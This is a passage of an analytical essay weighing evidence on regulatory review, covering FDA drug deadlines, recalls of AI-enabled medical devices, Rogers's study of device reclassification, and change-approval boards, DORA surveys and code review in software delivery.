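American drug review provides evidence on speed under a single set of standards. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA works to deadlines. These are six months for therapeutically vital drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). In 2008 the fees were paying for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs, and the agency promised to meet the ten-month limit for 90% of applications, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

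Congress has to keep renewing the programme, so an agency that often misses its deadlines puts its budget at risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this tempts officials to hurry, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a rushed approval takes years to emerge, if anyone notices it. They found that the FDA's decisions clustered just before the deadlines.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved close to a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. Between 1993 and 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black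 box" warning, the strongest the FDA can put on a label.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of warnings can change the result, and the count was disputed. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of its own.

Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with more years of data and more outcomes, including safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's expert advisory committees led them to suspect that deadlines most affect the last stage of review, when officials settle the label warnings and the risk management plan. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. When they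 corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the reply was partly the agency's defense of its own record.

The deadline effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile, partly because the direction of cause is uncertain. Reviewers can finish easy applications early, so the ones still open near the deadline may be those with the most worrying data. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on recorded characteristics to reduce this problem, but the records don't include reviewers' private doubts.

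Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, judged the programme as a whole favourably. They estimated the economic gains from getting drugs to market sooner and converted them into a health gain equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the programme and later withdrawn by companies for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to faster reviews and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

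Carpenter and Philipson measured different things. Carpenter compared drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs, nearly all of which came to market under the same programme. Philipson compared the programme with the slower reviews it replaced, so the estimated gain includes whatever the extra reviewers achieved. Carpenter counted drugs, which gave a warning on a rarely used medicine as much weight as one on a widely used medicine and left out the benefits of earlier access. Philipson counted life-years but included harm only from withdrawn drugs, leaving out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new black box warning. Both could be right, and Carpenter and colleagues noted that deadlines might still do more good than harm overall.

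The disputed FDA memorandum attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the arthritis drug Vioxx, which makes the figure of 56,000 life-years look less extreme. If each person who died lost three years of life, the loss from Vioxx alone would have been 81,000 to 165,000 life-years, more than Philipson's bound for all withdrawn drugs together. At ten years each, the loss would have been 270,000 to 550,000 life-years, which could cancel the programme's entire gain.

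However, that calculation attributes all of the deaths to faster review. If a slower FDA would have approved Vioxx anyway, a year later, faster review caused only the harm from one extra year on the market. The memorandum's estimate covers about five years of deaths, so one year accounts for roughly a fifth, or 5,400 to 11,000. At ten years of life each, that is 54,000 to 110,000 life-years, and the programme still saves more life-years than it loses. Whether faster review does more good than harm therefore depends on whether the extra months would have changed the FDA's decision or only postponed it. For Vioxx, postponement seems more likely, since the results of the trial that led to its withdrawal came five years after patients began taking it.

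In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that drugs work had made patients considerably worse off because it reduced the supply of new medicines. Grennan and Town reached the opposite conclusion for stents, but they studied a different product in a different period. They also estimated how much evidence a regulator should require, which Peltzman did not.

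If Carpenter is right, rushing to meet a fixed deadline causes more of the harm than fast review itself. The FDA could then allow short extensions when safety questions remain open and still keep the extra reviewers and most of the speed. Europe's new time limits for notified bodies have no set penalty and can be paused, so they should create less pressure to approve a doubtful device at the last moment, but they may also speed up reviews less.

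### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Medical AI software, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, often reaches the market with little clinical evidence. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by 2026, 78% of them in radiology, but researchers had tested only three for their effect on patients' health. Nearly all the authorised devices came through the 510(k) route, in which makers compare a new device with an older one, and the older device may never have had a proper trial either.

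Some makers test their devices clinically anyway, by running the software on stored scans with known diagnoses (retrospective validation) or on new patients as they arrive (prospective validation). Nearly all of these devices, tested or not, took the same route, so researchers can compare the two groups without the distortion in Dubin's figures.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind of fault that testing on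 patients' data should find.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. That figure may be inflated because a device that has been on sale for only a year cannot have a late recall, but early recalls were still more common when Lee and colleagues allowed for time on the market. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, after which the rate fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Many of the faults behind the early recalls must have been present at launch, and a more demanding review might have caught them.

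Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too fast. The comparison does not adjust for sales, however, and publicly traded companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for just over half of the 903.

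| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference in the raw figures mostly disappeared after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges are wide enough to be compatible with no difference. In the abstract, Ren and colleagues report an increased likelihood of recall for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the estimated risk was 1.39 times as high, with a range of 0.84 to 3.52. They had decided to treat an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence, a looser standard than usual.

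Hardware may explain some of the raw difference. Products that combined software with a physical device had a 12.1% recall rate, against 2.1% for software alone, so if makers of combined products report clinical studies less often, devices without studies will look worse for reasons unrelated to testing. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after launch, such as users operating the software in unintended ways. If poor testing causes such problems and they lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. The true difference probably lies between the raw and the adjusted figures.

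Devices with more evidence failed less often in both studies, but the two samples consist largely of the same devices, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. It is also unclear whether testing was the reason. Companies that pay for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways, and some may have tested their devices without saying so in the FDA's public summaries. Among recalled devices in Lee's sample, those with prospective validation had about as many recalls each (2.0) as those with retrospective validation (1.9), although prospective testing is more demanding. That comparison is based on few devices.

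Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A lapsing clearance would get a good device to patients early and limit how long a bad one stays on sale. It would depend on hospitals recording how patients fare with each product, information that was missing for European stents.

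## What happened when US device review was relaxed

In most of the comparisons so far, riskier products got the stricter review, or companies chose where to launch first. Rogers follows device types whose review the FDA relaxed, which largely avoids both problems, and counts the new products and injuries that followed.

### What the FDA relaxed

Between 1988 and 2015, the FDA announced decisions to move 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. Makers of new versions could then use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. In 1996 and 1998 the FDA also moved about 120 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer needed any review before selling a new version.

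Rogers treats the timing of these decisions as close to random because it depended on procedure and on Congress rather than on events in the market. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications. It reclassified a blood test for transplant patients because it was already reclassifying a similar one. It dropped review for the 1996 group to free staff for riskier products, and for the 1998 group because a law required it to list devices that no longer needed review.

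The FDA chose device types it considered safe enough for relaxed review, and for the 1998 group it included only types with no reported deaths in the preceding years. Rogers's results therefore describe the safer device types in each class.

Rogers compared the reclassified device types with three groups: matched types, types that the FDA reclassified later, and other types in the same medical field. The third group includes extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. Because the two share a market, a change for one might affect the other. Rogers prefers the matched group, which has two types with similar records for each reclassified one, but the innovation results after moves to Class II have the same direction whichever group is used.

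The outcome data come from FDA submissions, 1.2 million patents that Rogers linked to device types by keyword, insurance claims from 1996 to 2013, and 9.7 million reports in the FDA's database of device problems, which Rogers used for 1992 to 2019.

### More products and more firms

The table shows the estimated effects against the matched group, per device type per year.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Effect | Class II to I: before | Effect |
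|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| New firms submitting devices | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (not significant) | 0.21 | −0.4 (not significant) |

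Rogers's headline figure for moves from Class III to II, an increase of 140% to 315%, covers two of these rows, patents (140%) and submissions (315%). The 600% rise in new entrants looks large because it started from a very low base. A typical device type had gained a new firm about once every 14 years, and after the move it gained one about every two years. The 72% rise after moves to Class I counts new firms filing patents, because makers of Class I devices mostly submit nothing for the FDA to count. On that measure, the rise after moves to Class II was 164%, so the two effects differ by a factor of about two, not the eight obtained by comparing 600% with 72%.

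Submissions jumped immediately after device types moved to Class II, while patents rose over several years. The quick jump suggests that some products already existed, perhaps on sale in Europe, and that premarket approval had kept them off the American market. The slow rise in patents suggests that firms also did new research. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. To check whether large companies had simply set up subsidiaries, Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

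Patents are an imperfect measure because a keyword search also finds drugs and other related inventions. When Rogers used a language model to pick out true device patents, about two-thirds of the increase after moves to Class II remained. The effect of moves to Class I is much less certain, because the same filter showed an increase of about 130% but a filter based on the patent office's categories showed almost no increase.

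Procedure prices fell only after devices moved to Class I. Rogers reports a 32% fall in what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that use these devices, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a fall of about 27%. The estimate also depends on how procedures are linked to devices. Rogers used a language model to make the links, which covered 15 device types. With links made by professional medical coders, which covered 48 types, the fall was about 13%. Three other language models rated the first set of links more accurate, but this is weak evidence. Ten of the 15 device types are laboratory products such as blood tests, so the 27% figure may not apply to other equipment.

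### Injuries after each kind of move

Reports of serious harm rose after devices moved to Class II. Rogers calls the rise insignificant, which is accurate for all serious events combined. Hospitalisations, however, rose significantly relative to the matched comparison group and, under an alternative estimation method, relative to all three comparison groups. Rogers's summary that severe events did not increase is therefore better supported for moves to Class I. The Class II group has only 12 device types, so one popular implant could account for much of the rise.

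These are counts, and more patients probably used the devices once more firms were selling them. Using another method, Rogers estimates that hospitalisation reports were about 3.8 times the level expected without the move, so use would have had to grow almost fourfold for the risk per patient to stay the same. Rogers could not check whether it did, because only three of the 12 device types can be linked to insurance claims. Total injuries probably rose, but the risk per patient is unknown.

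Rogers estimates that after device types moved to Class I, hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. But these device types averaged only 0.14 hospitalisation reports a year before the move, and the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.8. Reports cannot fall below zero, so most of the effect must come from an increase in reports about the comparison devices.

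In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution suspected that a change in the FDA's database might have distorted the results. The database first included manufacturers' reports in 1996, when many of the moves to Class I happened. If this raised the counts for comparison devices more than for reclassified ones, it would look like a safety gain. The similar trends before the moves would also be less reassuring, because both groups had very few reports then.

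In the 2025 version, Rogers accepts that the new reports probably exaggerated the early decline, repeats the analysis without manufacturers' reports, and still finds a fall in serious events. But judging by today's reporting shares, this check rests on a small part of the evidence. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, health facilities file about 0.5% of the reports in the American database and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. Many injuries also go unreported. Rogers replies that manufacturers are unlikely to have stopped reporting when review ended, because the law requires them to report serious events and they face criminal penalties if they don't.

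Recalls provide a separate check. Recalls of the reclassified types were similar to those of matched types for about seven years after the moves, then fell to roughly half. Recall data start in 2000, however, so Rogers could not confirm that the groups had similar recall rates before the moves. Injuries per procedure also fell, but that result covers only the 15 device types linked to claims.

### Lawsuits in place of review

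Rogers's main explanation for a safety gain is that manufacturers lost a legal defence. In the early 1990s many American courts held that FDA clearance protected a device maker from injury claims under state law. A maker of cleared devices then had little to gain in court from exceeding the FDA's requirements. Class I devices have neither clearance nor this protection, so their makers can reduce the damages they expect to pay by making the devices safer.

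This incentive is weaker for small firms, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a design change costs $500,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million judgment from 2% to 1%. A large company saves $1 million in expected damages, so it makes the change. A company with $10 million in assets would go bankrupt after such a judgment, so the change saves it only $100,000 in expected damages. That is less than the change costs, so it leaves the design alone.

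Rogers tested the explanation by comparing companies of different sizes. After moves to Class I, the largest third of listed companies became more than 150% more likely to file at least one patent that mentions safety. This increase was weaker among smaller companies, and their serious events fell less. The data cover only listed companies, so they leave out the smallest firms, and smaller firms increased their overall patenting most. Rogers suggests that regulators require small makers to carry liability insurance, since an insurer that pays for injuries has a reason to demand safer designs.

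A further test uses more than 200 device types that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 2015. Most such devices had already lost their protection from lawsuits by then, so the change removed the review without altering liability. Serious events did not change significantly, and neither did recalls, which were tracked for up to eight years. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers concludes that liability, rather than competition or innovation alone, explains the earlier gains.

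The 2015 result fits Fiedler's explanation just as well. There was no sudden inflow of manufacturers' reports that year, so if the database caused the earlier gain, there should have been no gain in 2015. The 2015 moves show more clearly than the earlier ones that dropping the 510(k) requirement for these devices caused no harm that Rogers could detect. For these devices, *s* in the break-even rule, the share of defects that review catches, was probably close to zero.

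The legal history also fits poorly with the liability explanation. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from liability in 1996, the year of the first group of moves. The 56 types that moved in 1998 had therefore lost much of that protection two years before the FDA reclassified them. The court's decision may explain some of the improvement that Rogers attributes to the end of review.

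In *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that innovation itself makes devices safer and that clearance by similarity discourages makers from using newer, safer technology. After the 2015 moves, many new firms arrived but safety did not improve, which counts against this view. But the decline in recalls after the 1990s moves took about seven years to appear, so the follow-up on the 2015 moves may be too short.

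Relying on lawsuits also has drawbacks. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability takes up to 3.8% of device makers' revenue, and earlier research suggests that it can discourage innovation and threaten small firms. However, a research brief from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, reports no slowdown in device makers' patenting because of litigation, and no fall in new products outside the category in dispute.

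### How old a product type should be

Rogers's other explanation is that review is more useful for new types of device, because nobody yet knows all the ways they can fail and tests before sale can reveal some of them. After decades of use, engineers have written the known failures into technical standards, and a review adds little.

Rogers dated each device type from its earliest patent, clinical study or FDA submission, then compared its age at reclassification with the later change in the share of its problem reports that were serious. Safety results were better for types that were older when reclassified. The estimated effect on safety changed from harmful to harmless at about 30 years for moves to Class II and about 63 years for moves to Class I. More than 80% of today's Class III types are past the first age, and a quarter of Class II types are past the second. Rogers sees these types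 as candidates for lighter review.

The thresholds are much less precise than they look. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, including some that manufacturers had petitioned to reclassify. The 63-year figure rests on a relationship that is not quite statistically significant, and it oddly implies that lower-risk devices need twice as long. Both relationships weaken when Rogers uses the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports. That share would also fall if new makers reported more trivial faults, even if patients were no safer.

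The FDA's reasons for reclassifying a device type may also matter more than the type's age. A 30-year-old device type still in Class III may be there because the FDA knows of dangers that the reclassified types did not have. Fiedler similarly argued that the types the FDA downgraded differ greatly from other Class III devices. The study does not cover new types of product, and for those the maturity argument supports review before sale.

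However, when device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents increased less for the older ones, so a regulator who waits until a technology is well understood gives up some of the innovation.

### What changed between versions

Rogers revised the paper substantially between November 2023 and December 2025.

| Estimate | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from Class III to II in the study | 13 | 12 |
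| New firms after moves to Class II | up about tenfold | up 600% |
| Hospitalisation reports after moves to Class II | +2.4 a year (not significant) | +3.0 a year (significant) |
| Serious events per use after moves to Class II | no rise (six types) | too few types to estimate |
| Citations per patent after moves to Class I | up as much as tenfold (significant) | up 87% (not significant) |
| Procedure prices after moves to Class I | down 25% | down 32% |
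| Hospitalisations after moves to Class I | down 93% to 97% | down 61% to 71% |

Nearly every result kept the same direction in the revision, which makes the general picture more credible, but the sizes changed. The most important change concerns safety after devices moved to Class II. In 2023, Rogers reported that the rise in serious events disappeared after adjusting for use, but the revision no longer has that result.

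Estimates of the total economic gain changed even more. Rogers put the possible benefit of ending review for all Class II devices at up to $55 billion a year in February 2023, and at $132 billion that November. The second figure comes from multiplying $53 million a year per device type by 2,500 types, although the FDA had chosen the types behind the $53 million for their good safety records. The 2025 paper still uses the $53 million estimate.

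Rogers estimates that moving a device type to Class II brings $32 million a year in benefit from new patents and about $11 million in harm, with each death valued at $10 million. On these figures, the benefit exceeds the harm unless the move causes more than about three extra deaths per device type per year. Rogers assumes that society gains 20% of the patents' stock-market value. Fiedler questioned that share and asked whether research costs should be deducted. If the true share were 5%, the benefit would be $8 million and the moves would do more harm than good. The harm estimate is also probably too low, because Rogers values a hospital stay at $22,000 and adds nothing for pain or lasting injury.

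### The case against lighter review

Critics of the 510(k) route cite recalls to argue for more testing before sale. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes Zuckerman and colleagues' analysis of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices that had come through the 510(k) route, including 13 Class III devices, which are meant to have premarket approval.

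Far more devices go through the 510(k) route than through premarket approval, so that percentage does not show that the route is dangerous. Differences in recall rates probably reflect how dangerous the devices are, both between the two routes, as in the figures from Dubin and colleagues, and within the 510(k) route. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, recall rates ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, although the latter group had only 41 devices.

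A better argument is that small changes add up when makers repeatedly win clearance by showing similarity to an older device, which the FDA calls a predicate. One device may use a slightly different material from its predicate, the next may use a different power source, and after many steps the latest product may have little in common with anything that doctors have tested in patients. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* names this drift as one cause of the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. Makers have also used recalled devices as predicates, so a known fault could pass to a new product. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back through 771 comparisons with predicates. Some trails ended early because the FDA's public records did not name the predicate.

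Rogers's study does not settle this worry. After devices moved to Class II, patents grew quickly in topics such as catheters and coatings. Rogers reads this growth as a sign of better products, but new materials are also one way devices drift from their original design.

Both sides accept that the 510(k) route is weak. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that the route cannot assure safety. Critics infer that implants need clinical trials, while Rogers and Tabarrok infer that simple devices can do without 510(k) review. Both could be right. Only eight of the 113 serious recalls involved devices exempt from review, although roughly a third of all device types are exempt. The two sides mainly disagree about devices such as spinal fusion implants, which went from clinical trials to clearance by similarity in 2008. Rogers's injury data end in 2019, so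 harm from gradual design changes might not appear yet.

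## Approving software changes and revalidating certified products

The FDA decisions that Rogers studied removed or relaxed the review required before a device goes on sale. Most products keep changing afterward, and a regulated firm has to decide which changes need a new check. The evidence on everyday software changes comes mostly from surveys. The evidence on certified products includes recall counts and, for encryption, a public list of products awaiting review.

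### The steps of a change approval

Suppose a bank's developers want to correct how its payment system rounds foreign currency amounts. In the traditional process, a developer files a change request that describes the change, the systems it touches, the test results and the steps for undoing it. Someone rates its risk by how many customers it could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. Routine changes may have standing approval, but riskier ones go to a change advisory board, which checks for conflicts with other work and approves, rejects or postpones them. An operations team then installs the change during a set release window, often at night, and watches for errors. If payments start to fail, the team rolls back to the previous version.

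Most of the time between writing a software change and releasing it is spent waiting. If the board meets every two weeks, a request filed on a random day waits a week on average. A weekly release window that isn't timed to follow the meeting adds another half week on average. A correction that takes an hour to write therefore reaches customers about ten days later, not counting time spent on paperwork.

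Regulated firms usually justify their change approval process by separation of duties, the principle that someone other than the author must approve a change. The payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework for US federal agencies both require it, according to DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Many companies also interpret the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting, and SOC 2, an audit standard for service providers, as requiring it. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) describes auditors who take the principle to mean that people who write code must never install it. Puppet, which sells automation software, argues that firms can often satisfy the rules by having a colleague review the code, automating its installation and logging who did what.

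None of those rules requires a board. The use of boards comes more from ITIL, a set of management practices that a British government agency developed in the 1980s and most large companies later adopted. Firms in the same industry also differ widely. Puppet sorted its respondents into four groups by how much they relied on formal approval and on automation, and financial firms were prominent in three of them.

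The trading firm Knight Capital shows why a second person should check a software installation. In August 2012 a technician installed new trading code on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, no second technician had checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. Rolling back made things worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. A colleague or a script comparing the eight servers would have caught the mistake, but a board that met a week earlier to discuss the change probably would not have.

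### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from the yearly surveys behind DORA. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) analysed more than 9,200 responses from technical staff in 110 countries. Where an outside body had to approve changes, teams released less often and took longer to get a change into use. Outside approval had no effect on how quickly teams recovered from failures and a negligible effect on how often changes failed. Teams that relied on peer review, in which a colleague reads the code before it goes in, performed better.

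*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) pooled about 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017 and compared four arrangements: outside approval of every change, outside approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Outside approval was associated with slower delivery, fewer releases and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not associated with performance. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better than teams with outside approval.

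In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, so changes accumulate into larger, riskier batches. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group, which fits Stern's finding that FDA guidance shortened device reviews.

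Respondents with heavy approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, but this is less damning than it sounds because DORA classed only about 12% of its 2019 respondents as low performers. If half of all respondents had heavy approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, against 7% of the rest, so about five in six respondents with heavy approval would not be low performers.

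Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey by an analyst firm, which found that sending every change to a board was unrelated to availability, business results or the change failure rate, but that organisations with effective change management had much better availability. The second result may be partly circular, because people whose systems rarely go down tend to rate their process as effective. Forrester also objects to reading DORA's work as a case against change management, because DORA compared central approval with approval by the team and never tested having no controls.

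### Why the link to failures is hard to read

The surveys provide convincing evidence that approval slows software changes, since several had similar results and waiting for a fortnightly meeting plainly adds days. Their evidence on failures is much weaker, and not only because the answers are self-reported.

In its 2014 survey, Puppet Labs found no significant correlation between the change failure rate and its other performance measures, so it dropped the rate from its overall score. The rate was also not strongly correlated with any specific practice, including automated testing. Its lack of correlation with the use of approval boards is therefore weak evidence about the effect of boards. Respondents may not know how often their organisation's changes fail.

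DORA's later performance groups combine release frequency, the time a change takes to reach users, recovery time and the failure rate. The first two measure speed, and a two-week wait for board approval directly lengthens the time a change takes to reach users. A firm can therefore slip toward the low group because of its approval board, even if the board prevents failures.

Batch size distorts the failure rate too. DORA defines the rate as the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and one deployment can contain many changes. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A team that releases changes one at a time has a failure rate of 2%, while a team that releases 20 together in a monthly window has a 33% chance that at least one is faulty. If the second team's board catches half the faults, its rate falls only to 18%, still nine times the first team's. Its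 users would meet half as many faults, yet it would rank far lower in the survey. Large batches do make failures harder to diagnose, since staff must work out which of the 20 changes broke the system, but the rate exaggerates this disadvantage.

The direction of cause is the hardest problem, because firms often add approval boards after outages. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have fragile old systems where 30% of changes fail, and the other 80 have sound systems where 10% fail. Half of the fragile firms and a quarter of the sound ones set up boards. If boards did nothing, the average failure rate would be 16.7% at firms with boards and 12.9% at the others. If boards prevented 23% of failures, the two averages would be equal and a survey would find no link. A finding of no correlation could therefore mean either that boards are useless or that they are moderately useful but more common at troubled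 firms.

DORA interprets the same pattern as a vicious circle in which outages lead to more approvals, which lead to larger batches of changes and more outages. That could well happen, but neither a one-time survey nor yearly surveys of different people can show which of the two explanations is right.

Puppet Labs did not survey a random sample, and few of its respondents faced the rules at issue. In 2014 about a third worked in technology or web software, 7% in banking and finance, and 3% in healthcare. A retailer's website can recover from a bad release in minutes, but a bank that sends 200,000 wrong payments has to get the money back. The cost of a defect (L in the break-even rule) is much larger for the bank, so an accurate average across all respondents could still be wrong for banks.

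DORA also describes its own 2014 result confusingly. In 2019 it wrote that the 2014 data had shown heavy approval to be negatively correlated with change failure rates, which would literally mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. The 2014 report had found only a negligible effect.

Some boards may also exist in name only. Puppet found a group of firms, mostly mid-sized and often in older industries, that had both heavy approval processes and heavy automation. Their staff reported that approvers often passed changes without proper consideration and that teams bypassed the process without consequences. A board like that catches almost nothing but still imposes the full delay, so an average across all boards understates how much a careful one could catch.

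Incident records would be better evidence than opinions. Large firms log each change, who approved it, when it was deployed and which outages followed. A firm that abolished its approval board one department at a time could compare serious incidents per 1,000 changes in each department before and after, using the departments that still had the board as the comparison group. Counting incidents per change, and weighting them by customers affected, would also avoid the batch problem.

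### Code written with AI

AI coding tools have increased the number of changes that somebody has to check. In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 respondents in June and July 2025, found that AI use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA also tested whether fast repairs made up for the extra failures and found no sign that they did, since instability harmed products and staff as much among heavy AI users as among others.

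These estimates compare people with similar traits and working conditions, but as with the approval surveys, a third factor could explain the results. For example, teams already under pressure to ship may both use more AI and break more things. DORA's measure of adoption also includes how much a person trusts AI output, so it partly measures attitude.

DORA's 2025 survey also sorted respondents into seven profiles. About 40% belonged to two groups that were both fast and stable, which may be because they had better engineers and more modern systems. A given team might still reduce its failures by checking more and shipping later, so DORA's conclusion that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth doesn't follow. Another 15% reported high quality at a slow, deliberate pace, and 17% had stable systems but felt that inefficient processes wasted their effort. Some of that last group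 may be going through approvals they don't need, though their stability may also depend on those approvals.

By 2026 companies were changing their checks to handle the growing number of code changes. Spotify reported that AI had more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, and it revised its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported on a study of 22 million automated workflows from August 2026 by CircleCI, which sells automated testing. Builds on the main version of the code were succeeding more often after a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering faster because changes were piling up in review.

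A board that spends two hours on 40 changes gives each one three minutes. If the number of changes doubles, each gets 90 seconds unless the firm holds more meetings, lets the queue grow or sends fewer changes to the board. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA, in a later report on the returns from AI, recommended investing in automated tests and small batches rather than delaying adoption.

### What peer review and tests catch

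DORA recommends replacing approval boards with peer review and automated tests. In its surveys, teams that use these practices are faster, but research on code itself is mixed on whether the practices find defects.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examined code review at Microsoft, where developers named finding defects as their main reason for doing it. Of the 570 review comments classified, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code. The 14% doesn't measure the share of defects that review catches, and those comments could still prevent expensive failures. The figures do suggest that reviewers spend more effort on keeping code readable than on finding defects. Readable code may also prevent later mistakes, which a count of comments wouldn't show.

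In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared components of three open-source projects. They estimated that components where few changes had been reviewed had up to two more defects after release, and those where reviewers participated little had up to five more. Krutauz and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis in 2020 and found a weak and inconsistent link between review and later defects. Carefully reviewed components may differ in other ways, such as who maintains them, so the effect of review is probably real but smaller than first estimated.

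The case for automated tests is stronger for faults in error-handling code. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data systems. A unit test, which is a small automated check of one piece of code, could have reproduced 77% of them. Of the failures that brought down a whole system, 92% came from code that mishandled an error the software had already detected, and simple tests of error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of these whole-system failures. The sample contains only faults that got past the projects' existing reviews and tests, so it shows that more tests would have helped but not how much the existing ones already caught.

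Tests also miss some defects. They run in an environment that differs from the live one, and as DORA notes, serious outages often arise from interactions between components that are each working within their normal range. Firms therefore add a staged release, in which a new version first goes to perhaps 1% of users and spreads only if error rates stay normal. This limits the loss L from a defect but doesn't catch more defects before launch. It works well for a web page, but much less well for a payment that can't be recalled or a device inside a patient.

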